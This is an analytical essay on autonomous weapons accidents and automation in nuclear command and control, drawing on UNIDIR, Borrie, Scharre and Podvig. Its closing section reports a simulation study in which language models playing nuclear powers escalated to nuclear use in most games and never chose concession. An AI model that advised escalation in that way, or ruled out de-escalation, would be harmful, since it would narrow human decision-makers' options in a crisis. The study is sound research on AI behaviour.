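UNIDIR also looks at the people who design and approve these systems. Designers work with limited time and money and decide how much testing is enough, while policy makers decide how much risk is acceptable. If they approve a weapon that nobody can fully understand and then hold its operator responsible for what it does, the operator becomes what UNIDIR calls a designated scapegoat. This is unfair to the operator and makes another accident more likely, because the people who could change the design have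 less reason to do so.

### The air-defence record

Air-defence systems provide the best evidence, because they have long combined automation with human supervision. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 24 March a battery misidentified a British Tornado as an incoming missile. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft malfunctioned, and the operator accepted the system's classification and approved the shot, which killed the crew. An Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question".

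On 2 April a Patriot battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that in its current mode this would make it fire. The missile it launched hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile had turned towards that aircraft.

These two aircraft accounted for 18 per cent of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. But the rate was tiny relative to the opportunities for error, since 60 batteries were operating while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Scharre concludes from this that even a weapon with only a one in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter would attack about 100 over a million encounters.

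Scharre treats both cases as normal accidents. The loss of the F/A-18 fits that description fairly well, but the loss of the Tornado fits it less well, because the fault in the identification equipment had shown up in many training exercises and nobody had fixed it. Hopkins would probably call that a management failure.

The best-known earlier case involved a different kind of error. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked and that its data showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. They would have done better to rely on the system's data. The case supports UNIDIR's doubts about human supervisors under pressure, but it is not an argument against automation,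 since a better display or a more autonomous system might have helped.

### Simple weapons and Scharre's fail-safe

UNIDIR's argument depends on autonomous weapons being complex and tightly coupled, and many may be neither. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles for more than two and a half hours, looks for radar signals and dives onto the source. It carries one warhead and attacks once, and a fault in one Harpy does not spread to the next. Scharre thinks the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled settings. Such a weapon can still hit the wrong target, such as a radar beside a school, but this would be a predictable result of a crude rule. Limits on where and for how long an army may use the weapon would greatly reduce that danger.

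Even simple weapons can share a flaw. Suppose 1,000 of them each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a battle. On average one will fail, whether the faults are independent or not. If they are independent, all 1,000 will practically never fail together. But if the only risk is a single flaw in their common software, there is a one in 1,000 chance that they all fail in the same battle. Human soldiers also make mistakes, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same one at once. The risk of simultaneous failure is probably the best reason to worry about autonomous weapons even if they prove safer than people on average, and it does not depend on Perrow's theory.

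It also explains why Scharre values the human operator more than UNIDIR does. He compares the operator to a circuit breaker. The Patriot crews did not prevent the first mistake, but people could stop the batteries before they shot down many more aircraft. A fully autonomous version might have kept firing until it ran out of missiles. Even a weapon that stops obeying orders but does not fire could close off an area. Scharre calls this "accidental mining" and credits Borrie with the point.

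UNIDIR's claim that a supervisor cannot reliably prevent accidents is compatible with Scharre's claim that a supervisor can limit the damage. The amount of damage depends on how quickly the weapon fires and whether the operator can still reach it, so a supervisor helps less in the situations where armies most want autonomy, such as defence against a mass missile attack or operations under jamming.

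Stephanie Carvin, a Canadian political scientist, also applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in her 2017 paper *Normal Autonomous Accidents*. Her work and Scharre's give the UNIDIR report some support but not independent confirmation, because all three start from the same theory. Scharre also cites Borrie's 2014 talk and thanks him for his comments.

### From the report's proposals to the 2026 review conference

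UNIDIR offered policy makers three options. The most demanding was to prohibit autonomous weapons, or to suspend their introduction until states agreed on standards for preventing accidents and on how to verify that those standards were met. Anyone who wanted to introduce such a weapon would have to demonstrate its safety, much as campaigners had demanded for cluster munitions. UNIDIR thought the prospects for this were dim. Another option was to set technical standards for testing, risk assessment, training and fail-safe devices, although UNIDIR suspected that reliable fail-safes might be "a pipe dream". At the very least, it wanted states to discuss accidents in their CCW talks.

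States have partly taken up the last suggestion. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the CCW's group of governmental experts, never uses the word "accident", but several provisions would reduce the risk of one. It would prohibit using a weapon if the user cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the laws of war require. Under the draft, states should also test weapons in realistic conditions, take measures against automation bias, and make sure that they can deactivate a weapon in time or that it can disable itself. Clear displays and better training should reduce "unintended engagements".

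However, the draft requires states to investigate only incidents that may have broken the laws of war, so they might not have to investigate an accident like the loss of the Tornado. It also does not require a developer to prove to anyone outside its own government that a weapon is safe. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in March 2026 that more complex systems could not be tested reliably in any case.

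The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The CCW's review conference that November could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, and says the underlying dispute is over whether existing law is adequate. The conference instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to work out an instrument, and left open whether it will be binding.

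## Automation and AI in nuclear command, from 2017 onward

By 2017 Borrie was also studying nuclear command and control, the sensors, communications, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of nuclear weapons. An error there could be far worse than an accident with a single warhead, because a government might fire hundreds of missiles in response to a false alarm. *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (Borrie, Caughley and Wan, 2017), a UNIDIR volume by 12 contributors, examines the probability of a nuclear explosion, which experts understood less well than the consequences.

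Human judgement had been vital in recognising past false alarms, and Borrie and colleagues warned that greater reliance on automated systems could create misplaced confidence and new hidden interactions. They also found that secrecy prevents outsiders from assessing the risk or holding anyone accountable for it. The editors called it a myth that a state can fully isolate its nuclear command from outside networks.

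### Podvig on launch on warning

Pavel Podvig, a physicist who studies Russian nuclear forces, wrote the volume's chapter on command accidents. His main concern is launch on warning, a posture that lets a state fire its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves an American president at most eight minutes to decide. A Russian president would have less time, and in some scenarios the missiles would land before he could start deliberating.

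Radar and satellite operators routinely dismiss most ambiguous signals. The serious false alarms came from events that nobody had prepared for, so procedures helped, but someone usually had to use judgement as well. A military can fix a particular fault afterwards, for example by separating its training computers from its combat computers, but it cannot foresee every combination of events. During the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, Russian bombers were flying towards the United States in an exercise. American crews were loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft at three bases for their own exercise, and a third exercise was due to simulate a Russian bomber attack. Russia grounded its bombers and the Americans cancelled their exercises.

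Podvig also disputes the common assumption that better warning systems are safer. Operators who trust a system may be less inclined to question it, and a more sensitive system detects more things that they could misread. In September 2013, at a tense point in the Syrian war, Israel tested its missile defences over the Mediterranean. A Russian radar detected the test missile, and Russia put the command centre of its General Staff on high alert. Russia had only recently added that radar to its network and would otherwise have noticed nothing. Podvig accepts that having no warning at all would also be dangerous, but he argues against treating better sensors as a safety measure in themselves.

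Borrie would prefer states to give up launch on warning and take their missiles off high alert, but he doubts they will do so without a deeper change in nuclear policy. In the closing chapter, he and his co-editors list ways to gain time, such as turning on safety switches in missile silos, disabling the mechanism that opens the silo covers, or storing warheads apart from their missiles. They also favour no-first-use pledges and more exchange of data. Their model for data exchange was New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. They recognise that the same measures would not suit every state. Pakistan, for example, relies on nuclear weapons to offset India's stronger conventional forces and would probably want security assurances before it lowered its alert level.

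The editors think that even with all these measures together, a "floor" of risk would remain as long as the weapons exist. They base this on Perrow's theory and, like Borrie in 2014, do not estimate how large that risk is.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Borrie looked more closely at automation in *Cold war lessons for automation in nuclear weapon systems*, his chapter in the 2019 volume from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. He recounted three of the false alarms listed in *Too Close for Comfort*, the Chatham House study he had used in 2014.

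In November 1979 someone at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, mistakenly loaded a war-exercise tape onto a computer. The computer fed simulated data on an incoming nuclear attack into the warning system, and operators discovered the mistake only because they could check the radars independently. The United States tried to have at least two separate kinds of sensor to compare, but this precaution was expensive and the Soviet Union did not always have it.

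Borrie describes a false alarm on 3 June 1980 caused by the failure of a computer chip that cost less than a dollar. At 2.26 a.m., NORAD telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way. A few minutes later it raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was preparing to tell Carter, who would have had only minutes to decide how to respond, when a third call cancelled the alarm.

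In September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with five missiles when they knew the Soviet reply would be massive. He was right. The system had registered a reflection off clouds as missile plumes.

The 1979 and 1983 cases support different safeguards. In 1979 a second source of information exposed the error, which is an argument for redundancy. Petrov's reasoning in 1983 about what an American attack would look like is better evidence for Borrie's view that machines struggle with context.

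However, Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, questions how much depended on Petrov and calls the danger in 1983 "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm probably went up to the General Staff automatically, as earlier alarms had, and he found no evidence that senior officers were about to treat it as real. Even if they had, they would at most have sent a preliminary command, which makes a launch physically possible but does not order one. Soviet plans then called for waiting until nuclear explosions on Soviet territory confirmed the attack.

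This also weakens a premise of Borrie's chapter, that both superpowers adopted launch on warning. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union could have launched on warning but chose not to rely on doing so. The situation may be more dangerous now, because since 2020 Russia has reserved the right in its published doctrine to use nuclear weapons if it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking it. Podvig suspects, however, that the underlying procedures have changed little.

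### Dead Hand

The Soviet Union also came closest to automatic nuclear retaliation. In the early 1980s its leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order a reply, and that American missile defences would then stop the few missiles that survived. In Borrie's account, their answer was a system called Dead Hand, which they brought into service in 1985. It seems to have worked roughly as follows:

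1. The leadership sends a preliminary command that allows the nuclear forces to accept a launch order.
2. The system looks for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as seismic shocks, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If it finds them, it checks whether its communication links to the leadership still work.
4. If the links are dead, it gives the authority to launch to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
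5. Those officers can fire Perimetr, a set of signal rockets that transmit launch orders by radio to silos, submarines and bombers.

Accounts differ on both the names and the degree of automation. Some writers use Perimetr and Dead Hand as names for the same system, while Borrie uses Perimetr only for the rockets. Podvig uses "Dead Hand" for an arrangement in which a reserve command post would issue the launch order automatically, perhaps with no person involved. Soviet officials discussed this in the 1980s, along with the idea of telling the adversary whenever they switched it on. But the documents he cites indicate that it had too little support among the leadership and that the command system never operated this way. By some accounts, Russia still has Dead Hand in service.

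Borrie acknowledges that Dead Hand had a stabilising purpose, because leaders certain of retaliation could wait during a crisis. But the Soviet Union did not tell the United States about the system, so it could not make the Americans more cautious. The United States had similar signal rockets but never built them into an equivalent system, because it feared an accident.

The officers in the bunker do not reassure Borrie much, because if they have drilled the same checklist repeatedly, they may simply carry it out. Bruce Blair, a former US Air Force officer, made the same point about American missile crews. Some evidence points the other way. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent an order to go on alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. However, this happened in peacetime, and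 it was not an order to launch.

### The dumb-bell

Borrie pictures nuclear command as a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and early warning, and the other is the response after a decision. States have automated much of both. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which people still do themselves, as far as outsiders know. Borrie insists that "the weights should not touch". If they did, a fault in the warning system could lead directly to a launch, and nobody can recall a missile. Perrow, Sagan and the strategist Paul Bracken had warned of hidden interactions between warning and the rest of nuclear command.

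Automation can also weaken human control without anyone giving a machine the power to launch. If software combines the sensor data, estimates the probability of an attack and recommends a response, the president still decides, but may have neither the time nor the independent information to question the recommendation. Borrie thinks this could be as bad as turning the officers into parts of the machine.

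Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system produces ten serious false alarms in a decade, and that officers with independent information have a one in 1,000 chance of believing each of them. The chance that they believe at least one is then about 1 per cent. If they come to trust the software and the chance rises to one in 50 for each alarm, the chance over the decade rises to about 18 per cent. Better software should also produce fewer false alarms, but it would have to reduce them to about one in twenty years to bring the risk back to 1 per cent. There are no public data on whether modern systems have achieved such a reduction.

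Borrie doubts that today's operators would be as sceptical as Petrov, because they are used to smartphones, voice assistants and other devices that work remarkably well. Podvig's later research gives this some support. He found that Soviet operators knew their warning systems were unreliable and tended to interpret odd signals as malfunctions, so the equipment's poor quality offered some protection. Familiarity with AI could also make operators more sceptical, since most people who use chatbots have seen them present false information as fact.

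Borrie draws three conclusions from the Cold War:

- Both superpowers understood that machines had limits in nuclear command and needed human supervision, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from building Dead Hand.
- Automation may raise or lower the risk, depending on how designers build it and how well operators and adversaries understand its limits.
- Each nuclear-armed state should therefore learn how the others use automation, preferably through regular meetings between their militaries.

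The last of these seems the most practical, because it does not require anyone to disarm or agree on what AI can do. It may also be urgent, since Lora Saalman, a China specialist whom Borrie cites, found that Chinese views of the benefits and risks of machine learning in nuclear forces differ markedly from Western ones.

### The case for more automation

Borrie grants that faster and more reliable systems could reduce the risk by giving leaders better information in a crisis. The 1983 alarm is a good example, although he does not use it that way. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the satellite's signal incorrectly in difficult lighting, so a better program might not have raised the alarm.

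Vincent Boulanin, who edited the SIPRI volume, was less sure that recent advances in AI would transform nuclear deterrence, because AI and automation had already been part of it for decades. Nuclear forces also adopt new technology slowly because it may be unreliable or open to attack, and the US military was still coordinating its nuclear operations with eight-inch floppy disks. He did see major promise for machine learning in early warning and intelligence. This is compatible with Borrie's worry, because early-warning software can shape a leader's decision even if the command system stays old-fashioned.

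Other strategists want more automation. In August 2019 the American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States build its own version of Dead Hand, because new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. There is also some experimental evidence that automation strengthens deterrence. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) cites work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), who found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. An adversary has less reason to hope that the other side will lose its nerve. But a leader who cannot back down from a threat also cannot stop the system from carrying it out after a false alarm. More credible threats would therefore have to prevent enough deliberate attacks to outweigh the added risk of accidental war. Such experiments do not test whether they would, because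 they measure only how people perceive the threat.

Borrie calls human judgement "by no means infallible", and in 2020 he wrote a chapter for Chatham House on human rationality and nuclear deterrence. Deterrence requires leaders to weigh terrible consequences sensibly under great stress. If they often fail at this, they will sometimes fail to recognise a false alarm. Longer decision times and independent sources of information are therefore at least as important as keeping a person in charge.

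### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in charge of nuclear command, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The other five nuclear-armed states joined neither statement. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, although several nuclear-armed states voted against it. The UN is also starting a broader effort on military AI, as ABC News reported in *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

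The most recent appeal came on 4 December 2026, at the first review conference of the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. The treaty's 75 member states called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control and warned of the risks of AI in nuclear command, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

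A promise that a human will decide does not limit what software may do before that decision. The Arms Control Association, in *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), wants agreements that turn this general principle into operational safeguards. As one such safeguard, Borrie's dumb-bell suggests giving the people who assess a warning some information that has not passed through the same software as the warning. States would find it hard to verify this safeguard in one another's command systems, but each could adopt it for its own protection.

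### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, studied how AI models behave when they make the decisions themselves. He had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and announced an intention. They then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which could differ from the announced intention. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

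The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of strategic strikes or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column seems to include games in which a model only threatened strategic strikes, so actual nuclear use may have been somewhat rarer. In 95 per cent of the games both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and demonstrations, which is not the same as using the weapons. No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender, even when losing.

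Two of the results bear on Borrie's argument. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and only once. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars were accidents, in which the simulation escalated a choice that was already extreme. An accident is more likely to be catastrophic when a crisis has already gone that far. GPT-5.2 also escalated further under time pressure, reaching the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

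These results come from a small number of games, and 17 per cent probably means one game in six. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios. He also had no human players for comparison, although he cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Newer models may behave differently, and a model may not advise a real leader to act as it does when playing a fictional one.

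No government is known to be planning to let a language model launch nuclear weapons, so the study is more relevant to AI systems that advise leaders. If such a system's recommendations never include a concession, a president with eight minutes to decide may not think of one.

### Whether Borrie's expectation has held

In 2019 Borrie found it hard to imagine that people would explicitly delegate nuclear launch decisions to machines in the near future, though he thought the Soviet experience showed it was possible. As of December 2026 he appears to have been right, since no nuclear-armed state has announced doing so. This is weak evidence, because the Soviet Union did not announce Dead Hand either. The prediction was also fairly safe, because it covered only explicit delegation. Borrie was at least as concerned that software would gradually take over assessing an attack while people kept the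 formal power to decide, and outsiders still have no good way to tell whether that is happening.
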